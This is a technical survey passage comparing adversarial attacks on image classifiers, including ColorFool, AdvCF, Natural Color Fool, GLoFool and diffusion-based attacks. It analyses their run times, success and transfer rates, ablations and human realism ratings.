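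Inception-v3 is also a hard target. AdvCF succeeded on 88.7% of images here, compared with 94.9% to 99.5% against the other four classifiers. An easier classifier would probably speed up ColorFool. If ColorFool failed on only 10% of the images, for example, failures would add an average of 50 trials per image instead of 199, and the gap in time would probably be narrower.

Differences of a second or two between attacks mean little. Zhao and colleagues report that cutting K from 64 to 8 reduces AdvCF's time by 25% and its success rate by 15%. AdvCF then takes about 9 seconds per image, compared with 10 for I-FGSM, even though it does all the same work in the classifier and also bends the curves. Part of these times must therefore come from something other than the arithmetic. cAdv also processed smaller images, because its colouring network accepts only 224 × 224 pixels.

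### Batching matters more than the choice of attack

All these times are for processing one image at a time. When Zhao and colleagues ran AdvCF on 25 images at once, in 40 batches, the time fell from 12 seconds to about one second per image. This twelvefold speedup is far larger than the 3.3-fold difference between ColorFool and AdvCF. The ACE runs, also in batches of 25 on a P100, took about 2 seconds per image with up to 500 iterations.

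A batch of 25 images took about 25 seconds, only twice as long as a single image. Processing one image at a time evidently leaves most of the graphics card idle, and much of the 0.12 seconds per step must be overhead, such as starting each operation, that occurs once per step regardless of batch size. The single-image times therefore depend on the software as well as the attacks.

A batch for AdvCF has to contain different images, because each step of the attack starts from the result of the previous one. ColorFool could fill a batch with 25 candidates for the same image. If batching sped up ColorFool as much as it sped up AdvCF, ColorFool's time would fall from 40 seconds to about 3.3.

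For a large collection of images, AdvCF would still be about three times as fast as ColorFool. For a single photograph, AdvCF would still take 12 seconds, and ColorFool would be faster but would still fail more often. This is an estimate because Zhao and colleagues timed only AdvCF in batches. ColorFool would gain less from batching if its colour conversion runs on the CPU, because larger GPU batches would not speed up that step.

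### Random search inside the same filter

ColorFool and AdvCF differ in more than their use of gradients. ColorFool adjusts about eight numbers and protects certain regions, while AdvCF adjusts 192 and protects none. Zhao and colleagues removed these differences by building a random version of AdvCF that uses the same curves and the same limit ε, but draws the parameters uniformly from the permitted range instead of following the gradient.

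The random version succeeded much less often, even with ten times as many trials. It also used more computation, since ten forward passes take as much as about three to five gradient steps. The gap widened as K grew, because more pieces raised the success rate of the gradient-based version and lowered that of the random one. Zhao and colleagues had found the same pattern with ACE, and repeating the random search several times gave almost identical results.

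They explain the decline by the size of the search space, which grows exponentially with K. The way the parameters combine probably matters too, because the curve's height at any point depends on a sum of parameters, and in a sum of many independent draws the high and low values largely cancel out. For example, the middle of the curve starts at a brightness of about 128 out of 255. With ε = 16, a random draw typically moves it by about 23 levels if K = 8, but by only 8 if K = 64. Most random curves with many pieces are therefore close to the diagonal and barely change the image.

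Following the gradient avoids this cancellation because it can push neighbouring parameters in the same direction. If every θ in the lower half rises to its maximum and every θ in the upper half stays at its minimum, the middle of the curve moves from 128 to 240 for any K.

The experiment is good evidence that gradients help in this filter, but it tests a weak random search. The random version doesn't use the results of earlier trials, and its independent draws rarely produce the broad colour shifts that the filter allows. A version that drew a few large bends and filled in the pieces between them would search a much smaller space. ColorFool's search is closer to that design, since a single pair of random numbers can recolour every non-sensitive region at once.

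### Using the filter to train a classifier

The number of attempts matters most when an attack runs many times, as in adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on AdvCF images made from the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. At 50 attack steps per image and 30 passes through the data, that comes to 75 million gradient steps. Replacing each step with ten random trials would take 750 million forward passes, and the resulting images would probably be weaker attacks.

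Training on AdvCF images also helped against ColorFool, even though the training included no ColorFool images. Under a ColorFool attack, the classifier trained on AdvCF images had 42.4% accuracy, compared with 7.4% for an ordinary classifier and 0.7% for one trained on I-FGSM images. However, training on AdvCF images lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.6% to 87.2%.

### How acceptable the images look

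A slower attack might still be worth using if its images looked better. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk an original photograph and two adversarial versions of it. The workers imagined sharing the picture on a site such as Facebook and chose the version they found more acceptable. The test covered 222 photographs on which all four colour attacks had fooled at least one of the black-box classifiers. For each photograph, the researchers kept the judgements of the ten workers who had done best on control questions.

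| Attack | Chosen over ReColorAdv | Chosen over cAdv | Chosen over AdvCF | Chosen over ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | – | 44.3% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| cAdv | 55.7% | – | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| AdvCF | 32.9% | 32.0% | – | 60.1% |
| ColorFool | 30.3% | 26.0% | 39.9% | – |

ColorFool was the slowest attack, and workers chose its images less often than any rival's. Zhao and colleagues also inspected the images and found unrealistic colours in regions that ColorFool is allowed to recolour freely, and visible faults where the segmentation network had misplaced the borders between objects.

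Workers preferred AdvCF's images to ColorFool's, but they clearly preferred cAdv and ReColorAdv, which took three seconds longer per image, to AdvCF. Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's result to its tighter limits on colour than on brightness, since people notice changes in colour more. ReColorAdv's images tend to look like faded photographs. cAdv changes colours in smaller areas, and workers preferred it most clearly where AdvCF had given a familiar object an unnatural colour.

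The budget of 500 trials may have made ColorFool's images look worse, since a larger budget tends to give milder images. But running more trials would have taken even longer.

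## Natural Color Fool and GLoFool: getting more from each random draw

ColorFool does not use the results of failed trials. Two later attacks make better use of their random draws. Natural Color Fool (NCF) takes its colours from real photographs, keeps the best of 50 draws and improves it with gradients. GLoFool is gradient-free and combines gradual colour shifts like ColorFool's with photo filters that can work at full strength from the first trial.

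### How Natural Color Fool works

*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first builds a library of realistic colours from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. For each of 150 kinds of object and surface, it sorts the examples into 20 colour styles and keeps the colours of one example per style. Cars, for example, have 20 palettes, all taken from photographs of cars.

The attack runs on a surrogate:

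1. A segmentation network identifies the kinds of object in the image and the share of the pixels that each kind fills.
2. The attack draws a random palette for each kind and mixes the palettes in proportion to those shares.
3. It recolours the image to match the mixture and runs the surrogate. The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one.
4. After 50 draws, it keeps the one with the highest loss.
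5. It takes 15 gradient steps to adjust the recolouring and raise the loss further.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done ten rounds, and returns the image with the highest loss.

NCF recolours every pixel with the same formula, x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where x is the pixel's colour in Lab space, μ is the average colour of the image and μ_H is the average colour of the mixture. T is a 3 × 3 matrix that gives the new image the same spread of colours as the mixture. Even though NCF segments the image, it can't recolour a wall and leave the face in front of it unchanged, because the formula doesn't vary between segments. NCF also changes lightness, which ColorFool leaves alone. The gradient steps adjust only the nine entries of T, each by at most 0.2.

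Ten rounds take 150 gradient steps, plus 500 forward passes for the draws. If each gradient step counts as two to three forward passes, the total is 800 to 950 forward passes. The published algorithm does not stop early, so an easy image takes as long as a hard one.

Much of this work can run in parallel, including the ten rounds. A graphics card with enough memory could test all 500 draws in a few large batches and then refine the ten best candidates together. Only 15 gradient steps would have to run one after another, compared with 100 in AdvCF's timing test.

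Yuan and colleagues used an NVIDIA TITAN Xp but published no run times, explaining in the conference's checklist that they lacked space. Any figure in seconds therefore has to come from later tests by others.

### What the draws and the gradients each add

Yuan and colleagues also removed the parts of the attack one at a time. They used the same 1,000 competition photographs as Zhao and colleagues, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last column of the table shows their average results on eight classifiers that the attack had not used. All the rates are shares of all 1,000 images, including those a classifier got wrong before any attack.

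| Version | Draws tested | Gradient steps | Success on Inception-v3 | Average on eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NCF | 500 | 150 | 83.8% | 46.8% |
| Without restarts | 50 | 15 | 70.5% | 40.3% |
| Without gradient steps | 500 | 0 | 66.1% | 38.5% |
| Without either | 50 | 0 | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| One random draw, not selected | 0 | 0 | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Unaltered images | 0 | 0 | 19.2% | 11.1% |

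After 50 draws, another 450 add 14.5 percentage points to the success rate on Inception-v3. Fifteen gradient steps add 18.9 points and take as much computation as 30 to 45 forward passes. For the same computation, the gradient steps therefore gain 13 to 20 times as much. The version without restarts uses less than a fifth of the computation of 500 random draws and succeeds more often.

The comparison somewhat favours the gradient steps, because they can also reach colours outside the library, while random draws are limited to mixtures of its palettes. Yuan and colleagues did not run a stricter test, which would have made random changes of up to 0.2 to the entries of T.

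The gradient steps achieve little without the random draws. When the attack started from the image's original colours instead of the library's, it fooled ResNet-50 by transfer on only 14.2% of the images, compared with 47.6% for the full attack. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.5% of the unaltered photographs. The limit of 0.2 keeps the gradient steps close to their starting point, so only a random draw can change the colours greatly.

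The ablation also shows how much images differ in difficulty. A single draw raises the error rate from 19.2% to 27.3%, so it flips about 10% of the images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. Fifty draws flipped about 40% of those images and 500 draws flipped about 58%, whereas 50 draws would have flipped 99.5% if every image had a 10% chance on each draw. Most of the later draws must have gone to images that the library's colours rarely or never flip. This fits the finding that success stopped rising after about ten restarts.

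NCF's main advantage over ColorFool is that its images transfer better to other classifiers. The two perform about equally on Inception-v3, at 83.8% and 84.1%, but ColorFool's images fooled the eight other classifiers only 29.8% of the time on average. One unselected draw from NCF's library comes close to that, at 26.4%, without running any classifier. This is probably partly because NCF's colour changes are stronger. ColorFool stops at the first colours that work, which are often mild, while NCF always changes the whole palette.

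Taking colours from real photographs does not guarantee a natural-looking picture. Fazlija and colleagues had people rate images from NCF and five other attacks, and counted a change as imperceptible if the average rating stayed within 0.2 points of that for untouched photographs. None of the six attacks stayed within that margin.

### GLoFool: filters at full strength, colour shifts that grow

GLoFool, by Agarla and Cavallaro, needs only the predicted label. It first divides the image into regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, which finds 52 regions per image on average at the chosen setting. Each iteration then makes a new candidate from the original image:

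1. Apply six photo filters in random order, each at a random strength: contrast, saturation, tone curve, sharpening, vibrance (which strengthens dull colours) and sepia.
2. Shift the colour of every region in a random direction on the a–b plane of Lab space, by a random distance between zero and d.
3. Run the classifier. If the label has changed, stop; otherwise increase d and start again, for up to 1,500 iterations.

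The limit d grows evenly to 128 units at the end, so the region shifts have a schedule like ColorFool's, but the filters have no schedule. GLoFool protects no part of the image. With 52 regions, it draws 104 numbers for the colour shifts alone, compared with at most eight in ColorFool.

Agarla and Cavallaro tested the two parts separately and together. Each table entry gives the mean number of iterations in the successful attacks, followed by the success rate (the share of 1,000 images whose predicted label changed).

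| Attacked classifier | Filters only | Region shifts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56 at 89.5% | 358 at 93.8% | 82 at 99.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 78 at 80.0% | 346 at 87.5% | 119 at 98.2% |
| DeiT-B | 153 at 56.6% | 508 at 86.8% | 222 at 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 203 at 37.2% | 632 at 58.1% | 320 at 90.6% |

The filters work early or not at all, while the region shifts fool more images, but only once the disc of permitted colours has widened. With both parts, the average successful attack on ResNet-18 ends at iteration 82, when no region can shift by more than 7 units, so the filters must be contributing more than the shifts by then. On ConvNeXt-L the combination probably also fools images that neither part can fool alone. If the two parts failed independently, at least one would succeed on about 74% of the images, but together they reach 90.6%.

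### Why failures belong in the average

The iteration counts above leave out every failed attack. If a share s of the attacks succeeds after m iterations on average, and each failure uses all 1,500, the mean over all images is

s · m + (1 − s) · 1,500.

For region shifts on ConvNeXt-L, this gives 0.581 × 632 + 0.419 × 1,500, or about 996 iterations instead of 632. For both parts together, it gives 0.906 × 320 + 0.094 × 1,500, or about 431 instead of 320. The same calculation for all four classifiers gives the following means.

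| Attacked classifier | Filters only | Region shifts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 208 | 429 | 88 |
| Inception-v3 | 362 | 490 | 144 |
| DeiT-B | 738 | 639 | 248 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1,018 | 996 | 431 |

When failures are counted, the full attack is the fastest of the three versions on all four classifiers, and the filters alone are the slowest on ConvNeXt-L. When only successes are counted, the filters alone look fastest on every classifier.

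A mean over successes also compares different sets of images. On ConvNeXt-L, the mean of 632 covers the 581 images on which region shifts succeeded, while the mean of 320 covers 906 images, probably including many harder ones. An attack can lower its mean by failing on hard images. The corrected mean, however, depends on the budget. It measures the work done under a limit of 1,500 and doesn't estimate how many iterations the failed images would have needed.

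GLoFool-T, the version tuned for transfer, returns the third adversarial image it finds instead of the first. On ResNet-18, this raises the mean iteration count for successful attacks from 82 to 131. If the chance of success on an image stayed constant, the third success would take three times as long as the first, or about 246 iterations. It took far fewer, so the chance must rise as the disc widens, and the schedule is still delaying the first success. The extra iterations do not always improve transfer. Images made against ConvNeXt-L fooled DeiT-B 48.3% of the time instead of 42.1%, but images made against ResNet-18 fooled Inception-v3 no more often than before.

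### GLoFool beside gradient-based colour attacks

Agarla and Cavallaro ran the other colour attacks on the same images, using each attack's original code. GLoFool-Q is a version they tuned for image quality, with weaker filters and smaller shifts.

| Attack | Uses gradients | ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | DeiT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Yes | 92.7% | 84.0% | 72.5% | 56.8% |
| ACE | Yes | 99.5% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
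| AdvCF | Yes | 97.5% | 92.9% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| ColorFool | No | 93.0% | 82.3% | 75.8% | 50.7% |
| SemanticAdv | No | 92.3% | 74.9% | 73.3% | 48.7% |
| GLoFool-Q | No | 93.6% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| GLoFool-T | No | 99.6% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 90.6% |

GLoFool-T matches or slightly beats the best gradient-based attack on three classifiers and trails ACE by 6.6 points on ConvNeXt-L. It may also need less classifier computation. Counting failed attacks, it averages between 136 and 555 forward passes per image, while NCF needs the equivalent of 800 to 950. ACE would need the equivalent of 1,000 to 1,500 if it ran all 500 of its gradient steps.

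Besides running forward passes, GLoFool spends time in every iteration applying six filters, recolouring about 52 regions and converting the image between colour spaces. Agarla and Cavallaro report iterations but not seconds, so how long this processing takes is unknown. The attacks also had different limits on how much they could change an image. On ConvNeXt-L, GLoFool-T's images scored the lowest of all seven attacks on an automatic measure of similarity to the original, although their colours had changed less than with ACE or AdvCF.

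These results also cast doubt on ColorFool's 40 seconds in the earlier timing test. Zhao and colleagues reached a success rate of only 65.4% on Inception-v3 with 1,500 trials, whereas Yuan and colleagues found 84.1% and Agarla and Cavallaro found 82.3% on the same collection of photographs. Differences in which images were counted can explain only part of the gap. If the 65.4% covered only correctly classified images, including the images the model already misclassified would raise it to about 72%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in code or settings, and it matters for speed. At a success rate of 82.3% and a limit of 500 trials, failures would add 89 trials to the average per image, rather than 199.

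### Smarter proposals and one-pass filters

Random recolouring with a small budget has barely improved success rates. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks Imperceptible to Humans in Visual Recognition*, Park, Yeon and colleagues (2025) allowed only 100 attempts per image. Their attack picks a random pixel, finds all pixels of similar colour and repaints them in a random shade close to the original. It fooled a small CIFAR-10 network on 40.94% of 500 correctly classified images, compared with 39.79% for SemanticAdv under the same limit. The difference is about six images, too few to show that either attack is better.

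Choosing each candidate more intelligently helps far more. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) presents the Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA). In each round, a language model suggests one edit to the background, one to the weather and one to materials or colours. An image generator carries out the edits, the classifier scores the results, and the scores go back to the language model for the next round. The attack combines edits whenever doing so raises the loss. The language model also rejects images that look implausible or no longer show the original object.

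Song and colleagues compared ASA with four attacks that use pretrained networks to alter pixels, and limited all five to 100 queries. The first four columns of figures below are theirs, and the last counts each failure as 100 queries.

| Attack | Training beforehand | Seconds per image | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 11 minutes | 132 | 18.6% | 18.3 | 85 |
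| DIFAttack | 1.4 hours | 198 | 46.7% | 37.0 | 71 |
| CGAttack | 4.3 hours | 730 | 44.0% | 18.1 | 64 |
| MCGAttack | 19.3 hours | 1,052 | 82.6% | 4.2 | 21 |
| ASA | None | 26 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 14 |

MCGAttack has the lowest mean query count over successful attacks, but ASA's is lower when failures are included. MCGAttack is also the slowest attack in the table. Even if it used all 100 queries on every image, it took more than ten seconds per query, nearly all of it outside the classifier.

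ASA's 26 seconds are not directly comparable with ColorFool's 40 on a P100, because Song and colleagues used an NVIDIA B200, a much newer and faster card. Each ASA query takes roughly two seconds, most of which must go to the language model and the image generator. ASA's candidate images also differ from the originals in far more than colour. Against the Swin classifier, ASA succeeded on 89.3% of the images, NCF on 83.6% and ColorFool on 60.6%. But ASA's images scored only 0.78 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.96 for NCF and 0.95 for ColorFool.

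Query counts are not a reliable guide to run time, even when two attacks do similar work. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes a pixel attack that tests eight changes in parallel. In one comparison, the attack used 477 queries and took 1.0 seconds, while BruSLe, which runs its queries one after another, used 391 and took 1.9 seconds.

At the other extreme, an attack can do all its searching in advance. *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) uses gradients once, to train a small image filter that raises the classifier's loss on a set of sample photographs. It then applies the filter to any new image in a single pass, without trials or queries. Filters of 3 × 3 pixels fooled the classifier on 30% to 80% of images, depending on the network.

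The computation needed to train the filter is also modest. Training on 100 photographs for 25 passes takes 2,500 gradient computations, about as many as NCF uses on 17 images. Training on 3,000 photographs takes 75,000, as many as NCF uses on 500 images. Warnecke and Rieck propose the filter as a baseline and argue that researchers should weigh the extra success of a more elaborate attack against its extra run time and memory.

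## Colour and diffusion attacks timed on an A100 GPU

*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) timed ColorFool and nine other unrestricted attacks on an NVIDIA A100, which is four years newer than the P100 used in the earlier test. ColorFool took 12 seconds per image, compared with 40 on the P100. It was also faster than cAdv, a gradient-based attack that had taken less than half as long as ColorFool in the earlier test.

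### Time, success and transfer

Pan and colleagues used MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones, as the surrogate. They measured success on the same 1,000 competition photographs as Zhao and colleagues. The success rate is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack. Before the attack, MobileNet-v2 got 12.1% of the images wrong, and the nine other classifiers got an average of 6.2% wrong.

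| Attack | What it changes | Seconds per image | Success on MobileNet-v2 | Average on nine other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | Shapes | 0.41 | 56.6% | 8.0% |
| tAdv | Textures | 4.88 | 99.9% | 24.2% |
| ACE | Colours | 6.64 | 99.1% | 11.5% |
| SemanticAdv | Colours | 8.80 | 90.8% | 32.9% |
| SCA | Any content | 9.85 | 93.0% | 54.5% |
| NCF | Colours | 10.45 | 93.2% | 40.3% |
| ColorFool | Colours | 12.18 | 93.3% | 13.5% |
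| cAdv | Colours | 18.67 | 96.6% | 30.9% |
| AdvST | Style | 19.25 | 97.0% | 39.4% |
| ACA | Any content | 125.33 | 93.1% | 54.4% |

Six of the ten attacks are slower and transfer less well than at least one other. ACE is worse than tAdv on both measures, and NCF, ColorFool, cAdv, AdvST and ACA are worse than SCA. ACA's transfer rate is practically the same as SCA's, but it takes 13 times as long. SCA is only 0.6 seconds faster than NCF, which is a negligible difference. ADef is by far the fastest attack, but its images fool other classifiers hardly more often than unaltered photographs do.

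Four attacks, tAdv, SemanticAdv, SCA and NCF, are faster than ColorFool and succeed more often. SemanticAdv is also a random search, but a simpler one than ColorFool. An attacker who has the model's weights and only wants to fool MobileNet-v2 would do best with tAdv, which takes 40% of ColorFool's time and almost never fails. Of the attacks in the table, only ColorFool and SemanticAdv can run directly on the target without its weights.

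AdvST's transfer rate is doubtful because six of its nine transfer figures are identical to those in another row of the same results, for NCF images made against ResNet-50. So many matches are unlikely to be chance, and a copying error is more likely.

### Why the two ColorFool timings disagree

| Attack | Seconds on the P100 | Seconds on the A100 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 40 | 12.18 | 3.3 times |
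| Gradient-based colour filter | 12 (AdvCF) | 6.64 (ACE) | 1.8 times |
| cAdv | 15 | 18.67 | None (24% slower) |

On the P100, ColorFool took 3.3 times as long as the colour filter and 2.7 times as long as cAdv. On the A100, it took 1.8 times as long as the filter and two thirds as long as cAdv.

The change of card probably explains little of this. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) timed nine attacks on an NVIDIA L40 and on a newer Blackwell card. The attacks ran 1.5 to about 2.2 times as fast on the newer card, so the ratio between any two of them changed by a factor of at most about 1.5. The ratio of ColorFool to cAdv changed fourfold between the P100 and the A100. A newer card should not slow cAdv down, so cAdv must have done more work per image in the second test or run less efficiently.

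The surrogate better explains ColorFool's speed-up. MobileNet-v2 needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of Inception-v3, the classifier in the P100 test, which speeds up every forward pass and gradient step. It is also much easier to fool: ColorFool failed on 39.8% of the images against Inception-v3 and on about 7% against MobileNet-v2, and each failure uses all the allowed trials. If the limit was 500 trials in both tests and successful runs took 100 on average, the mean over all images falls from 259 trials to 127. Each trial would then need to be only 1.6 times faster to account for the rest of the speed-up. An easier target does not shorten a gradient-based attack that always runs a fixed number of steps.

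Smaller images may also have made ColorFool faster. The competition photographs measure 299 × 299 pixels, and MobileNet-v2 normally takes 224 × 224. If Pan and colleagues shrank the photographs before attacking them, ColorFool had about 44% fewer pixels to recolour. Shrinking them would not have sped up cAdv, because its colouring network already worked at 224 × 224 in the P100 test.

The number of steps also differed. Zhao and colleagues gave every gradient-based attack 100 iterations, whereas Pan and colleagues used each attack's default settings. ACE can run for up to 500 steps, so the fall from 3.3 to 1.8 comes partly from comparing against a different filter with a different number of steps. Software also affects run time. In batches of 25 images, ACE took only about 2 seconds per image on the older P100, less than a third of its time on the A100.

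Pan and colleagues do not give ColorFool's trial limit, the early-stopping rules, the image size in the timing test or the batch size. The two papers therefore show that the card, the surrogate and the filter changed, but not how much each change contributed or whether ColorFool is generally faster than cAdv.

Some of the older figures may not be new measurements. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACA, used the same photographs, the same ten classifiers and seven of the same rival attacks. In the results of Pan and colleagues, the averages for SCA and AdvST include the surrogate, while those for ACA and the seven older attacks exclude it. This would be expected if Pan and colleagues had added new rows to an existing table, but it is only a hint, and it concerns success rates rather than times.

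If the times were reused as well, they could still support the claim that SCA is far faster than ACA, because a different software version or processor is unlikely to produce a thirteenfold gap. They could not be used to rank SCA, NCF and SemanticAdv, whose times are within two seconds of one another. The same ColorFool figure in two papers would also count as only one measurement.

### Getting a gradient through a diffusion model

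ACA and SCA both use Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. The attacks first find noise that the model turns back into the given photograph. They then shift that noise slightly and denoise it again, which can change shapes, textures and colours together.

Ordinary backpropagation would choose the shift by carrying derivatives back through the classifier and then through every denoising step. Chen, Li and colleagues report that storing the intermediate results of all those steps overflows the memory. ACA therefore uses a shortcut called the skip gradient. At step t, a noisy image is √αₜ times the clean image plus some noise, where αₜ is a known constant. If the noise term stays fixed, the clean image changes 1/√αₜ times as fast as the noisy one, or about 14.6 times at the noisiest step. ACA multiplies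 the classifier's gradient at the finished image by this constant and treats the product as the gradient at the starting noise.

The constant has no effect because ACA rescales each gradient and then uses only the signs of its entries. In practice, the attack applies the classifier's gradient at the image directly to the noise.

SCA uses a faster solver that needs only 10 to 20 denoising steps. Pan and colleagues argue that the skip gradient becomes too inaccurate with so few steps, so SCA estimates the missing part by random probing:

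1. Denoise the current noise x and run the classifier on the resulting image.
2. Run a backward pass through the classifier only, which gives g, the gradient with respect to the image.
3. Add a small random change σδₙ to x and denoise again. Repeat this for N random directions δₙ.
4. Measure how far each change moved the image in the direction of g.
5. Average the random directions, giving more weight to those that moved the image further.

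With D for the whole denoising process, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1/(N·σ)) · Σₙ ( g · [D(x + σδₙ) − D(x)] ) · δₙ.

A probe needs no stored intermediate results, so memory use does not grow with the number of denoising steps. The attack takes longer, however, because each attack step requires N + 1 runs of the denoising process instead of one, where N is the number of probes. SCA takes ten attack steps, for a total of between 100 · (N + 1) and 200 · (N + 1) denoising steps. Pan and colleagues do not report N. Ten probes would mean 1,100 to 2,200 denoising steps in under ten seconds, so they probably used few probes or ran them in batches. SCA still needs the surrogate's weights for step 2, so it is a gradient-based attack with one estimated part.

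To test the estimate, Pan and colleagues ran SCA against ViT-B, a vision transformer, in three versions.

| Treatment of the diffusion model | Success on ViT-B | Average on four other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient estimate | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| Skip gradient | 59.6% | 23.5% |
| Random probing | 89.0% | 56.7% |

Random probing clearly works better in SCA. The skip gradient can still work well in other attacks, since ACA uses it and reaches 87.7% on the same classifier. The gap between the first two rows is puzzling because SCA's update, like ACA's, depends only on signs, so multiplying by a constant should change nothing. The two versions must have differed in some other way.

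The test included no timings, so how long probing takes is unknown. Pan and colleagues attribute SCA's speed to the faster solver and to a new way of finding the starting noise. ACA also has to tune an extra input to the model for every photograph before the attack begins, which SCA doesn't need to do.

### Replacing the classifier's gradient as well

Chen, Cheng and colleagues removed the remaining gradient too. Their Latent-ZOsignSGD attack sends partly denoised images to the target classifier and estimates a useful direction from its output probabilities, so it needs no surrogate. The table compares it with three attacks that follow a surrogate's gradients. The times are for ResNet-50. The last column gives the accuracy left after the attack, averaged over 11 classifiers that were 89.4% accurate on unaltered images.

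| Attack | Seconds on the L40 | Seconds on the Blackwell card | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM (changes pixels) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 41.9% |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, up to 360 queries | 10.3 | 6.5 | 21.3% |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, up to 720 queries | 12.2 | 7.6 | 12.1% |
| DiffAttack | 18.3 | 10.9 | 39.4% |
| ACA | 115.3 | 63.2 | 38.6% |

The query-based attack was faster than both gradient-based diffusion attacks and lowered the classifiers' accuracy more. It lowered accuracy more partly because it had direct access to the target's probabilities, whereas the other attacks had to transfer from a surrogate. However, it has to be rerun for each new target, while one transferred image can be tried on any number of classifiers.

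The attack spends most of its time finding the starting noise and denoising. Doubling the query limit added only 1.9 seconds on the L40, or about 5 milliseconds per query. At that rate, 360 queries account for less than a fifth of the 10.3 seconds. Queries are fast only because the attack decodes the partly denoised image and sends that to the classifier. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues finished the denoising before every query, the same query limit took 39.8 seconds on the Blackwell card.

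### An attack that skips the denoising

An attack can avoid the memory problem by using only part of the diffusion model. Stable Diffusion contains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and decodes it again. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) changes the compressed numbers and skips the denoising, so it can backpropagate through the decoder in the normal way. The attack, LTA, takes 150 gradient steps and averages the loss at each step over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, so that the attack still works after other classifiers preprocess the image.

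The timings cover LTA and seven other gradient-based attacks, run on 100 images one at a time on a V100 GPU with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation across images.

| Attack | Seconds per image | Average success on eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 46.2% |
| ANDA | 1.59 ± 0.03 | 70.9% |
| MFAA | 1.80 ± 0.01 | 63.4% |
| BFA | 2.15 ± 0.09 | 82.2% |
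| ILPD | 4.89 ± 0.16 | 71.5% |
| P2FA | 22.71 ± 0.71 | 81.3% |
| LTA | 38.14 ± 0.57 | 88.7% |
| DiffAttack | 68.42 ± 0.17 | 45.9% |

LTA transfers best, but BFA comes within 6.5 percentage points of it in about an eighteenth of the time. DiffAttack is the slowest, at 68 seconds, and transfers no better than GI-FGSM, which takes half a second. DiffAttack's time is almost four times what Chen, Cheng and colleagues measured on the L40, so times from different papers should not be ranked together.

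The standard deviations are all below 5% of the mean, as expected for attacks that do nearly the same amount of work on every image. ColorFool's would be far larger because, with a limit of 500 trials, an image whose label flips on trial 25 takes about a twentieth as long as one whose label never flips. Pan and colleagues report only averages, which describe fixed-length attacks well but are a poor guide to how long ColorFool takes on a particular photograph.

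### Whether people take the images for real

A slow attack might be worth its run time if people accept its images as genuine. Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 participants to each rate 50 untouched photographs and 50 images from one attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, using a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real).

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, untouched | Gap |
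|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six gaps are far above the 0.2-point limit for passing as real. Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the gap is below the limit, because failing to find a difference would not prove that the images look alike. ACA took 14 times as long as SemanticAdv on the A100, but its gap is only slightly smaller. AdvPP had the smallest gap but rarely fooled the network.

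The gaps might be smaller for attacks on an ordinary classifier, since Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a hardened network may force an attack to make more visible changes. Shaar and colleagues ran a much smaller study, with eight participants, using images made to transfer to other classifiers. Participants judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be originals, compared with 19.0% of LTA's and 91.5% of the untouched photographs.

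Neither study included SCA. Pan and colleagues used automatic measures to support their claim that SCA's images look natural, and SCA scored best on three of the four measures that compare an image with its original. Such scores are weak evidence of what people notice. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures, NCF ranked best of the six attacks, although its images had the widest gap in the human ratings.

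## Small pixel changes: estimated gradients and Square Attack against PGD

Unlike colour and diffusion attacks, norm-bounded attacks can make only small changes to an image. They have to search over all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, where a random direction is almost useless. Gradient-free attacks therefore either estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or try random changes in a shape to which image classifiers are especially sensitive. Attacks that use random square patches need far fewer queries than those that estimate gradients. On most defended models, however, PGD and its successors still find more adversarial examples than either, with much less computation.

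### Estimating a gradient from the outputs

The most direct estimate raises one input number slightly, lowers it by the same amount and compares the losses:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / (2h)

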